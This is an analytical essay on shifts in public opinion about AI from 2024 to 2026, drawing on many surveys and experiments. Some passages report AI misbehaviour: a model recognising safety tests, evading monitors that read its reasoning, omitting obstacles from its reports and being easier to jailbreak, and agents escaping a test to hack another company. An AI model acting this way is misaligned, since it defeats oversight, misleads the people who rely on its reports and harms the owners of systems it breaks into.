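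Over the same three years, the public's opinion of what AI can do rose slightly, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell and then returned almost to its starting level. Gallup's published totals do not show whether the people who changed their minds about driving also changed their minds about harm.

### Who hears about the scores

Most people have probably never looked at a benchmark, which is a serious objection to explaining public concern by test results. Gallup's figures support this objection, since the public's ratings of AI moved by only a few points between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, while METR's time horizon rose from minutes to hours. The ratings would probably have changed more if people had been following the scores, though driving and financial advice are very different from METR's software tasks.

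The objection also weakens any claim that people have seen the scores and found them unconvincing, since people who have never heard of GDPval have not rejected it. Better scores might reassure or frighten many of the people who hear about them, but if few people do, concern in the polls would look much the same.

News of the scores reaches people indirectly. A February news story from Coast FM, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), called METR's chart a source of "excitement and unease" and wrote that the latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". A listener who heard that AI's abilities were doubling every few months would learn the alarming part of the chart but not its confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped bring about calls to slow AI development, including from Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders, before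 the idea reached American front pages in the summer of 2026. Investors cited the same chart as a reason to spend more on AI.

Many safety tests measure dangerous abilities, and a high score on them is a warning. This limits how well they can calm people, even though they deal with the danger itself. In its November assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of AI. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* goes through the company's report. OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards yet, but the result is reassuring only to readers who trust them.

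Other safety tests check how a model behaves. A good result on these should lower concern, provided that the model would behave the same way outside the test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 20% chance of a hidden fault and that a sound model always passes the safety test. If a faulty model passes only one time in ten, a pass cuts the chance of a fault to about 2%. If a faulty model recognises the test and passes nine times in ten, a pass cuts it only to about 18%. So a company can publish better safety results while careful readers remain almost as worried as before.

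OpenAI's report also contained some bad news. The new models were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and it adjusted what they refuse. One reader could take that as proof that the testing works, since the company caught the fault, while another could wonder what it had missed.

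## More use and knowledge, less comfort (2024–2026)

Few people follow benchmark scores, but about half of American adults now use a chatbot. Americans use AI more and feel better informed about it than before, yet they also expect more harm from it. This is evidence against the deficit model, the idea that people fear AI because they know too little about it, so experience with it should reassure them.

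In surveys that Gallup runs with Bentley University, 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% between 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac University found that both AI use and expectations of harm rose between April 2025 and March 2026. The share who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and to analyse data from 17% to 27%. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and in education from 54% to 64%.

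*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults. In it, 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and 44% used ChatGPT, more than double the share in 2023.

These trends are evidence against a simple deficit model, but they do not show that knowledge causes worry. We can't tell from national totals whether the people who learned more about AI are the ones who turned against it. Gallup's figure for harm was also 40% in 2023, so familiarity and pessimism have not always risen together.

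### Young adults

Opinion has shifted most among adults under 30, who use AI most. The share of them telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In Pew's surveys, which McClain and Park report by age, the share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, while the share who felt more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%.

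In Pew's February 2026 survey, adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to use chatbots (66% vs. 23%), but also more likely to expect AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years (48% vs. 35%). Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar age gap in concern. In their online survey of 2,519 people in October 2025, 57% of those aged 18 to 25 put AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over.

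Expected job losses do not seem to fully explain why adults under 30 are more concerned about AI than older adults, though many of them are starting their careers. The share of them telling Gallup that AI would reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. But this shift only brought them level with older adults. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 73% of adults under 30 and 72% of those aged 50 to 64 expected fewer jobs, yet 55% of the younger group and 47% of the older one were more concerned than excited about AI.

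The share of young adults who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly also fell, from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. In Pew's February survey, 25% of adults under 30 said that chatbots helped their creativity and 20% said that chatbots hurt it, whereas in the older groups clearly more people saw help than harm.

### People who say they know a lot

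Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults in March 2026 how much they felt they knew about AI. About 14% said a great deal, 31% a good amount, 34% just some and 19% hardly anything.

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Very excited | Not excited at all | Expect more harm than good in daily life | Expect more good than harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 79% | 12% | 36% | 54% | 40% |
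| A good amount | 39% | 83% | 7% | 24% | 53% | 40% |
| Just some | 35% | 83% | 4% | 28% | 55% | 33% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 70% | 3% | 54% | 61% | 22% |

The share of people who were very concerned was 19 points higher among those who said they knew a great deal about AI than among those who said they knew hardly anything. The gap narrows to 9 points when people who were somewhat concerned are included. Those who said they knew a great deal were also four times as likely to be very excited, so feeling well informed went with stronger feelings of both kinds. But people who said they knew the least were the most pessimistic about harm in daily life. Someone could therefore cite this poll to argue either that knowledge raises concern or that it lowers it.

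About 200 people said they knew a great deal, so the percentages for this group have a margin of error of up to 9 points after accounting for weighting. The 19-point gap in strong concern is too large to be chance alone, but the 9-point and 7-point gaps could be.

Quinnipiac did not test what people knew, so these answers also measure how informed they feel. An engineer who trains AI models and a person who watches alarming videos every evening could both say they know a great deal. Worry may also lead people to read more about AI. Politics may explain part of the pattern, since Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be very concerned (49% versus 28%) and to say they knew a great deal (15% versus 9%). Age probably does not explain it. Younger people rated their knowledge much higher, but the share who were very concerned was between 31% and 39% in every generation.

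Pew's February survey helps to explain why the measures disagree, because people who had heard more about AI expected more benefit from it but not less harm. Gottfried and colleagues found that those who had heard a lot were more likely than those who had heard a little to expect AI to be good for them personally (29% versus 17%), but equally likely to expect it to be bad for them (31% each). The main difference was that fewer of them were unsure. The figures for AI's effect on society followed the same pattern, with 39% of those who had heard a lot and 41% of those who had heard a little expecting a bad effect.

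Eom and colleagues found that about 74% of respondents agreed that an AI may be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 68% rejected the claim that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. Just over half had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Most Americans already know that chatbots can give false answers, their best-known fault, so an information campaign about it would tell them little. About the same share of people saw a high risk to society at each level of education, at 48% of those with no more than a high school education, 49% of those with some college and 48% of graduates.

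### What using AI does to opinion

Other studies link use and knowledge to milder views. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 Americans from an opt-in panel in May 2024. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they worried about eight possibilities, including faked photos in an election campaign, robots that recommend cancer treatment, and kitten-shaped robots that teach young children to read. The average rating was 4.45, and faked election material worried people most.

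Palm and colleagues then used regression, which estimates the link between two things while holding others constant. Using a tool such as ChatGPT was associated with 0.26 points less concern and 0.86 points more support for developing AI. The link with support was more than three times as strong, which fits Pew's finding that people who know more about AI see more benefits but about as much harm as others do.

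General attitudes to technology were also related to concern. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI. Each point of agreement went with 0.22 points more concern, so people at opposite ends of the scale would differ in concern by about 1.3 points, five times the difference for using ChatGPT. This comparison overstates the importance of the attitude question, though, because a person worried about AI would naturally agree with it.

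A survey like this cannot show whether using ChatGPT calms people or whether calm people are more willing to use it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) avoided this problem in *Rage Against the Machine?* by assigning use at random. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts and asked them to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge two opposing arguments, and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered questions about jobs, AI and government policy.

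Haslberger and colleagues preregistered the prediction that using AI would make people more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about the technology. But people in the ChatGPT group were no more likely to expect to lose their jobs. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them and that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses.

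This is good evidence that a useful half-hour with a chatbot can improve opinions of AI, at least for a while. But everyone in the experiment had already opened an account, and people who refuse to use AI might react differently. The tasks also suited ChatGPT, and participants lost nothing by using it, whereas an illustrator can lose work when clients start using it. The published version of the study, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), gives the change in attitudes less prominence. Its abstract reports that participants did not become more afraid for their jobs and that their support for policies such as retraining rose, but it leaves out their warmer views of AI.

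The experiment is compatible with the national polls. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share of adults who had never used AI tools fell six points, from 33% to 27%. If first use led 8 in every 100 new users to give up a negative view for good, the national share of negative views would fall by about half a point (6% of 8 points). In the same eleven months, the share expecting harm in daily life rose by 11 points. Using AI could make people's opinions less negative while something else made them much more negative.

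### Where experts and the public disagree

The best support for the deficit model comes from people who work on AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) compares a Pew survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024 with one of 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Pew drew the experts from a list of authors and speakers at 21 conferences on AI research, business, policy and ethics. Pew could not weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the exact make-up of the profession, so the results represent only the experts who replied.

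The table adds figures on specific worries from *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) and on areas of life from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*.

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
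| Positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| Positive effect on the economy | 21% | 69% |
| Positive effect on medical care | 44% | 84% |
| Positive effect on school education | 24% | 61% |
| Positive effect on arts and entertainment | 20% | 48% |
| Positive effect on news | 10% | 18% |
| Positive effect on elections | 9% | 11% |
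| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 62% | 53% |

Ignorance alone does not explain the public's worries about AI. Experts were much calmer than the public about its effects on work, medicine and schools, but about as worried about false information, bias, news and elections. AI's faults in those last four areas are well known, and learning more about them did not reassure the experts.

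On some questions, experts were more pessimistic than the public. Among experts, 62% expected AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and 38% expected fewer jobs for lawyers, compared with 23%. Half of the experts also thought AI could already drive people around better than a professional driver, while 19% of the public agreed. In these cases, knowing what AI could do gave the experts a reason to worry about jobs.

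Among the areas of life Pew asked about, AI experts and the public differed most on work and the economy, by about 50 points. Computer scientists know what an AI system can do, but its effect on wages also depends on employers, customers and governments, which they don't study. Their optimism about work and the economy therefore deserves less weight than their views on whether a chatbot makes things up.

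Experts were more negative about AI in a more recent comparison. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) and 212 members of the public in 2025, mostly in Europe. Respondents were recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange website, so the sample is not representative of either group. Among the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. For the future, the figures were 77% and 51%. Of the public, 56% saw no net benefit from AI in any of the listed areas, which included health care and research, compared with 21% of practitioners.

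Loakman and Lin concluded that the public needs to be better informed and that practitioners should listen more to people outside the industry. Their data only weakly support the first recommendation. About 30% of their public respondents worked in technology, though not in AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's. That group had only about 60 people, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

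### Knowledge, money or values

Besides knowing more about AI than the public, many experts earn well and would benefit in their careers if AI succeeded. Pew did not compare experts with members of the public with the same income, but surveys of the public alone suggest that income matters. In Quinnipiac's poll, 60% of people with household incomes below $50,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, and 26% expected more good. Among those with incomes above $200,000, 41% expected more harm and 52% more good. This 19-point difference in expected harm is much larger than the difference between people who knew a great deal about AI and people who knew hardly anything.

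In Pew's February 2026 survey, 66% of upper-income adults and 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, but the two groups had different expectations of AI. Among upper-income adults, 34% expected it to be good for them and 24% expected it to be bad. Among adults under 30, 20% expected a good effect and 37% a bad one. The groups overlap, since some young adults are well off, but people who are familiar with the technology can evidently still disagree about whether it will help or harm them. Higher income does not always go with optimism. Palm and colleagues found that, with other traits held constant, people with higher incomes were slightly more concerned.

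Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Working for a company may make people think better of the industry, but people who distrust it may also prefer to stay at a university. The two groups had similar views of the government and differed less on AI's overall effect on the country, which 55% of university experts and 63% of company experts expected to be positive.

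Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, compared the views of 330 American adults with those of 100 people whom Time magazine had named the most influential in AI in 2023. Among the influential people, academics, younger people and non-billionaires had views closer to the public's. The public worried about losing control of AI, while the influential people talked more about regulating it. Moreira and colleagues suspect that some of them talked about regulation to draw attention away from making money, but magazine interviews cannot show that. The two groups also expressed their views in different settings, since Time's journalists chose what to ask and print.

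Some of the gap comes from values. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners opposed companies training AI on copyrighted work without the owner's explicit consent, while 4% of the public and 31% of practitioners supported it. People can understand how training works and still disagree about what companies owe writers and artists, so a technical course would not settle the question. Practitioners also have an interest in the answer, since a consent rule would make their work slower and more expensive.

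AI experts' views differ by gender. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the public. Pew's figures do not adjust for the different kinds of work that men and women may do within the field. Gender cannot explain the whole gap between experts and the public, because experts of both genders were far more positive than their counterparts. Some combination of knowledge, career and interest in the subject probably explains the rest.

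### Other people's jobs

People are much more likely to believe that AI will reduce the number of jobs than to fear for their own. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% of adults expected fewer jobs, while 30% of workers were concerned about their own. Office workers were somewhat more concerned about their own jobs than manual workers (32% versus 22%), though the two groups were almost equally likely to expect a general loss of jobs. Employed women were more concerned about their own jobs than employed men (39% versus 23%).

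Zhang found a similar gap before chatbots became common. Some of it may be wishful thinking, but people can consistently expect fewer jobs overall and think their own is safe. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would nine in ten of those who thought their own was safe. People who keep their jobs can still suffer from a weaker labour market, for instance by losing the power to ask for a raise.

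Among all Gen Z adults (born from 1997 onwards), 81% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 26% of those in work were concerned about their own job. This may be because many have not yet started the career they want. A student who waits tables may feel secure in that job but worry about finding work as a lawyer.

People also distinguish between AI's general risks to others and to themselves. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 49% saw a high risk for society, 35% for the average American and 24% for themselves. Much of the concern in the polls is therefore about other people and the country. Haslberger and colleagues' experiment supports this reading, as using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their own jobs but did increase support for government-funded training. The researchers attribute that increase to concern for workers who might lose out.

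The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* uses data gathered in 2023, before many workplaces had adopted chatbots. According to the paper, people may come to feel more at risk as the technology improves and spreads. This change has begun in the United States, where the share of workers concerned about their own jobs rose by nine points between Quinnipiac's two polls.

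### Distrust of the people in charge

In the same March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests. 5% said yes, 47% said no and 46% did not know enough to say. Among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 64% said no, compared with 29% of those who felt they knew hardly anything.

Better informed people were more likely to say that the people leading AI did not represent them, mostly because more of them had an opinion. In the least informed group, 69% had no opinion, compared with 27% in the best informed group. Among those who answered yes or no, large majorities at every level of knowledge said they were not represented, including 88% of the best informed and 97% of the least informed.

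Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has also moved in step with opinions of AI. In Gallup's surveys, trust rose for two years after 2023, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell. Both trends reversed between 2025 and 2026, when trust fell from 31% to 27%. The drop was especially large among young adults, whose views of AI's harm worsened most. This fits the idea that distrust drives concern, but people who feel negative about AI may answer both questions negatively, so the figures can't show which came first.

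Some distrust has little to do with AI. Between 2024 and 2026, as the White House changed hands, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Overall concern in Pew's surveys barely changed in that time. Large swings in trust in government can evidently cancel out across the two parties, so the overall figure does not show how each swing affected concern.

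Pessimism about AI has persisted even as knowledge and use have grown, and distrust explains this better than ignorance does. Learning how a chatbot works gives a person no new reason to trust the company that sells it. But distrust does not explain the gap between experts and the public. Similar shares of university experts and the public had little confidence in companies (60% and 59%), yet 55% of those experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 17% of the public. The experts may be more optimistic because of their knowledge, their prospects, or the enthusiasm that led them to study AI.

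## The same technology, different levels of concern across countries (2025–2026)

American AI experts and the American public disagree about AI, and so do the publics of different countries. In 2025, concern was three times as high in Italy and the United States as in South Korea, although people in all three countries can use much the same chatbots and read about the same test scores. The abilities of AI therefore do not by themselves determine how worried people are.

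### One question in 25 countries

That comparison comes from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), which reports answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement in 25 countries. Interviewers spoke to 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, by telephone in most rich countries and face to face in most poorer ones. The American figures on concern come from Pew's June 2025 survey. The table also shows how many people had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively.

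| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 37% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 65% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 36% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 57% |
| *Median of 25 countries* | 34% | 42% | 16% | 55% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 70% |
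| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 46% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 72% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 55% |

Only in Israel and South Korea did excited people outnumber concerned ones.

In Japan, 53% of adults had heard a lot about AI, compared with 12% in Kenya. Across the 25 countries, this share was strongly correlated with national income (0.81) but only weakly with concern (about 0.36). People in the better informed countries were, if anything, slightly more worried, which is the opposite of what the deficit model predicts.

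Young Americans stand out for their concern about AI. Among people under 35, 47% of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of Greeks and 14% of Japanese and Israelis. Among people aged 50 and over, the share was higher in Greece (59%) than in the United States (54%). Being young and using AI a lot therefore do not by themselves explain young Americans' concern.

### Worry and hope measured separately

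Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked about concern and excitement separately in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, whereas Pew asks people to weigh one against the other. Their University of Melbourne study, partly funded by the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They divided the countries into advanced and emerging economies using the International Monetary Fund's classification.

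| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| At least moderately optimistic about AI | 61% | 82% |
| At least moderately excited | 51% | 74% |
| At least moderately worried | 64% | 56% |
| Willing to trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| Employees who regularly use AI at work | 49% | 72% |

The two groups differ by 8 points on worry and by more than 20 on optimism and excitement. Much of the apparent difference in fear therefore comes from differences in hope, and a hopeful country gets a low score for concern on Pew's question even if its people worry a good deal. The two kinds of question gave very different results in Japan, where 70% of respondents in the Melbourne survey said they felt worried, but most of those Pew interviewed said they were equally concerned and excited.

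Online surveys in poorer countries mostly reach educated people in cities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review that reprints the Melbourne results, gives Nigeria as an example. The effect can be large. In India, fewer than half of the people Pew interviewed face to face had heard even a little about AI, while more than 80% of employees in the Melbourne survey said they regularly used it at work. Gillespie and colleagues found that the gap between the two groups of countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. But this adjustment can't make up for leaving out people who are not online, so the true gap could be much smaller.

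The Melbourne team had also surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. By late 2024, the share of people who felt worried had risen from 49% to 62% overall, with increases in 15 of the 17 countries. In Brazil it went from 49% to 75%. Excitement increased only in South Korea, from 57% to 75%. The jump in American concern after 2022 was part of a wider change, so explanations specific to the United States, such as its party politics, cannot account for most of it.

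The polling company Ipsos runs a yearly AI Monitor, also mostly online. In spring 2025 it surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that 52% were excited by products that use AI and 53% were nervous about them. In the 2026 edition, which covered 32 countries, an average of 50% were nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in Britain 62% were nervous and 29% were excited. The list of countries changes from year to year, so small changes in the average are weak evidence that opinion has changed.

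### Income and expected growth

Ipsos found that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people expected it to help the economy. That expectation may explain their excitement, or both answers may reflect the same optimism.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI offers more to people where services are scarce. A program that reads X-rays helps a clinic with no radiologist more than a hospital with ten. In emerging economies, 82% of people said they had experienced or seen benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced ones.

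Wealth alone predicts concern poorly, however. South Korea, Israel, Japan and Germany are all rich but below Pew's median for concern, while Brazil is close to the top. Within the United States the relationship is reversed, with high-income Americans expecting more good from AI than poorer Americans do. A country's economic growth within living memory might matter more than its present wealth, which would fit South Korea, but none of these surveys tested that.

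### Trust in government

Concern about AI tends to be lower in countries where more people trust their government to regulate it. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, the correlation between trust and concern is about −0.51, or −0.42 without India, where trust was highest. The link also appears within countries. In Greece, 51% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were mainly concerned.

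There are many exceptions. Australians had more trust than most but were among the most concerned, and Nigerians had less trust than most but were among the least concerned. Supporters of the governing party also tended to trust their country more, so the question partly measures whether people like the current government.

Estimates of how many people trust their government to regulate AI vary a lot between pollsters. In the Ipsos data that Stanford HAI published, 31% of Americans trusted their government to do so responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 81% of Singaporeans. Pew's figure for the United States was 44%. For Argentina, Ipsos found 61% and Pew 33%, while for Hungary, Ipsos found 33% and Pew 56%. Ipsos asked about regulating "responsibly" and Pew about regulating "effectively", and they reached people in different ways. With disagreements this large,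 trust can at best explain broad differences between countries.

Gillespie and colleagues found that people's confidence in existing safeguards, and in the organisations that build and use AI, was the best predictor of their trust in AI. However, a generally trusting person would give high scores on all of these.

### Use at work and the news

If using AI reassures people, higher use at work in emerging economies could explain their more positive attitudes. But Stanford HAI points out that population-wide data show more AI use in richer countries. The Melbourne figures may partly reflect who answers online surveys in cities such as Lagos and Delhi.

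Changes over time also count against this explanation. In the 17 countries the Melbourne team surveyed twice, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% while worry also increased. Adoption grew most in Australia, Canada, the United States and Britain, which all had above-average concern in Pew's survey. Using AI may still make individuals less worried, as it did in the British experiment with ChatGPT, but the effect may be too weak to determine national opinion.

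There is less evidence on media tone. In the English-language articles about AI's harms that Allaham and colleagues counted, social, economic and environmental damage came up most often in South Africa, less often in the United States and least often in Israel. South Africans were much less concerned than Americans (30% versus 50%), and Israelis were less concerned than either. Three countries are too few to show whether media tone affects public concern, and many South Africans and most Israelis get their news in languages other than English. Researchers would need to compare the news people read with their survey answers.

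### Answering habits

Some national differences come from how people answer surveys. About a quarter of Indians and a fifth of Nigerians and Turks did not answer Pew's question on concern, while almost every American and South Korean did. South Koreans, Japanese and Germans were especially likely to choose the middle option.

Among people who took a side, 83% of Americans leaned towards concern, compared with 64% of Japanese, 54% of Indians and 42% of South Koreans. This measure brings India much closer to the other countries, so its very low figure of 19% is weak evidence that Indians are calm. The gap between South Korea and the United States remains.

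The interview method may also affect the results. The United States and Australia were the only countries where people could answer online, and both were near the top for concern. People may be more willing to say they are worried online than to an interviewer. That could raise the figures by a few percentage points, though Italy reached 50% by telephone.

### Why AI had not divided voters

High concern had not made AI a party issue by 2024. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why with a preregistered online experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. It ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024, and the samples matched each population on age, gender and region.

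Only 24% of respondents correctly said that systems like ChatGPT work by prediction, rather than by fixed rules or by copying the human brain, which is fewer than random guessing would produce. About two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition on the subject, so there was demand for political action that parties were not meeting.

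Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned the other participants to read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician, who promised growth and support for AI in an optimistic version and warned of lost jobs and promised to protect workers in a pessimistic one. A balanced version included some of both. Everyone could then choose one of three matching petitions on Change.org, or none. The table shows differences from the control group in percentage points.

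| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The statements mostly moved people away from what they already believed. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised worry about jobs mainly among optimists. Only about 3% of the whole sample signed a petition on the website, and just over half of the signers chose the balanced petition.

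Battiston and colleagues conclude that a politician gains little by campaigning on AI, because this draws voters towards the middle and makes them less willing to act. Their results support this better for hopeful and balanced messages than for alarming ones. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention and did not reduce signatures, so a party that warned about AI would have risked little. The invented politician also seems to have had no party, so the experiment could not produce the division that often appears once voters see which side their own party takes.

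When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in what they wanted politicians to do. The researchers also found no significant differences between the three countries in how people responded, although Pew found far less concern in Germany than in Italy or the United States. People in countries with different levels of worry can apparently react similarly to a new argument.

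### What seven publics want from regulation

Wanting AI regulated is different from fearing it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, using online panels with quotas for age, gender and education. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries, highest in China, Britain and the United States and lowest in South Africa and India. Seeing AI as risky predicted support for regulation, but trust in government and left-right ideology did not.

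Lundgren and Tallberg then ran a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between options whose features vary randomly and independently, so that researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation, was written by governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

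People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other features. This gap understates the preference for safety because both proposals had the same aim in roughly 43% of pairs. The figures imply that when the aims differed, people chose safety about 60% of the time.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Who should write the rules | National or international |
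|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
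| China | No clear preference | Government | National |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth. They also think the two leading AI powers have less to gain from international rules, and that people prefer private rules where the state is less able to regulate. These interpretations are reasonable, but a comparison of seven countries can't test them because the countries differ in too many ways.

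People in China strongly support regulating AI but show little sign of alarm. In the Melbourne survey, more than 80% of Chinese respondents felt optimistic and excited about AI, and 43% felt worried. People may want a government to control a technology because they expect it to be important and trust the government to control it well, so support for regulation is poor evidence of fear.

The preference for safety also depends on the alternative. In an Ipsos and Google survey reported by Stanford HAI, 58% of people worldwide thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41% chose protecting affected industries through regulation. Many people seem to want protection for themselves more than for industries, and a campaign for regulation would have to make clear which it is offering.

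## Agent break-ins, company warnings and the midterm elections (June to December 2026)

AI was not a party issue in the United States in 2024, but it was often in the news before the midterm elections of November 2026. Much of the coverage was about events rather than benchmark scores. AI agents broke into a company's computers, company heads asked for a slowdown, and towns voted on data centres that run AI models. Pollsters surveyed Americans repeatedly that autumn, but only a few had asked the same question before the events began.

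### Four months of warnings

In July, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and hacked into Hugging Face, and neither company knew at first. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. The same month, an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

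President Trump, who favoured fast development, called warnings about AI a "hoax". In September he met several technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC News report on The Pulse of NH. On 3 November the Democrats won control of Congress.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Far fewer people have probably heard of any AI benchmark, so the autumn was a better test of whether news about AI can change opinion than any new set of scores had been.

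### The autumn polls

The pollsters recruited respondents in different ways. AP-NORC, a research centre run by The Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, used a probability panel (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), as did Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post. YouGov, whose panel is opt-in, ran the polls behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), the second for The Economist.

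| Poll, 2026 | Dates | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Whether AI will act on its own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
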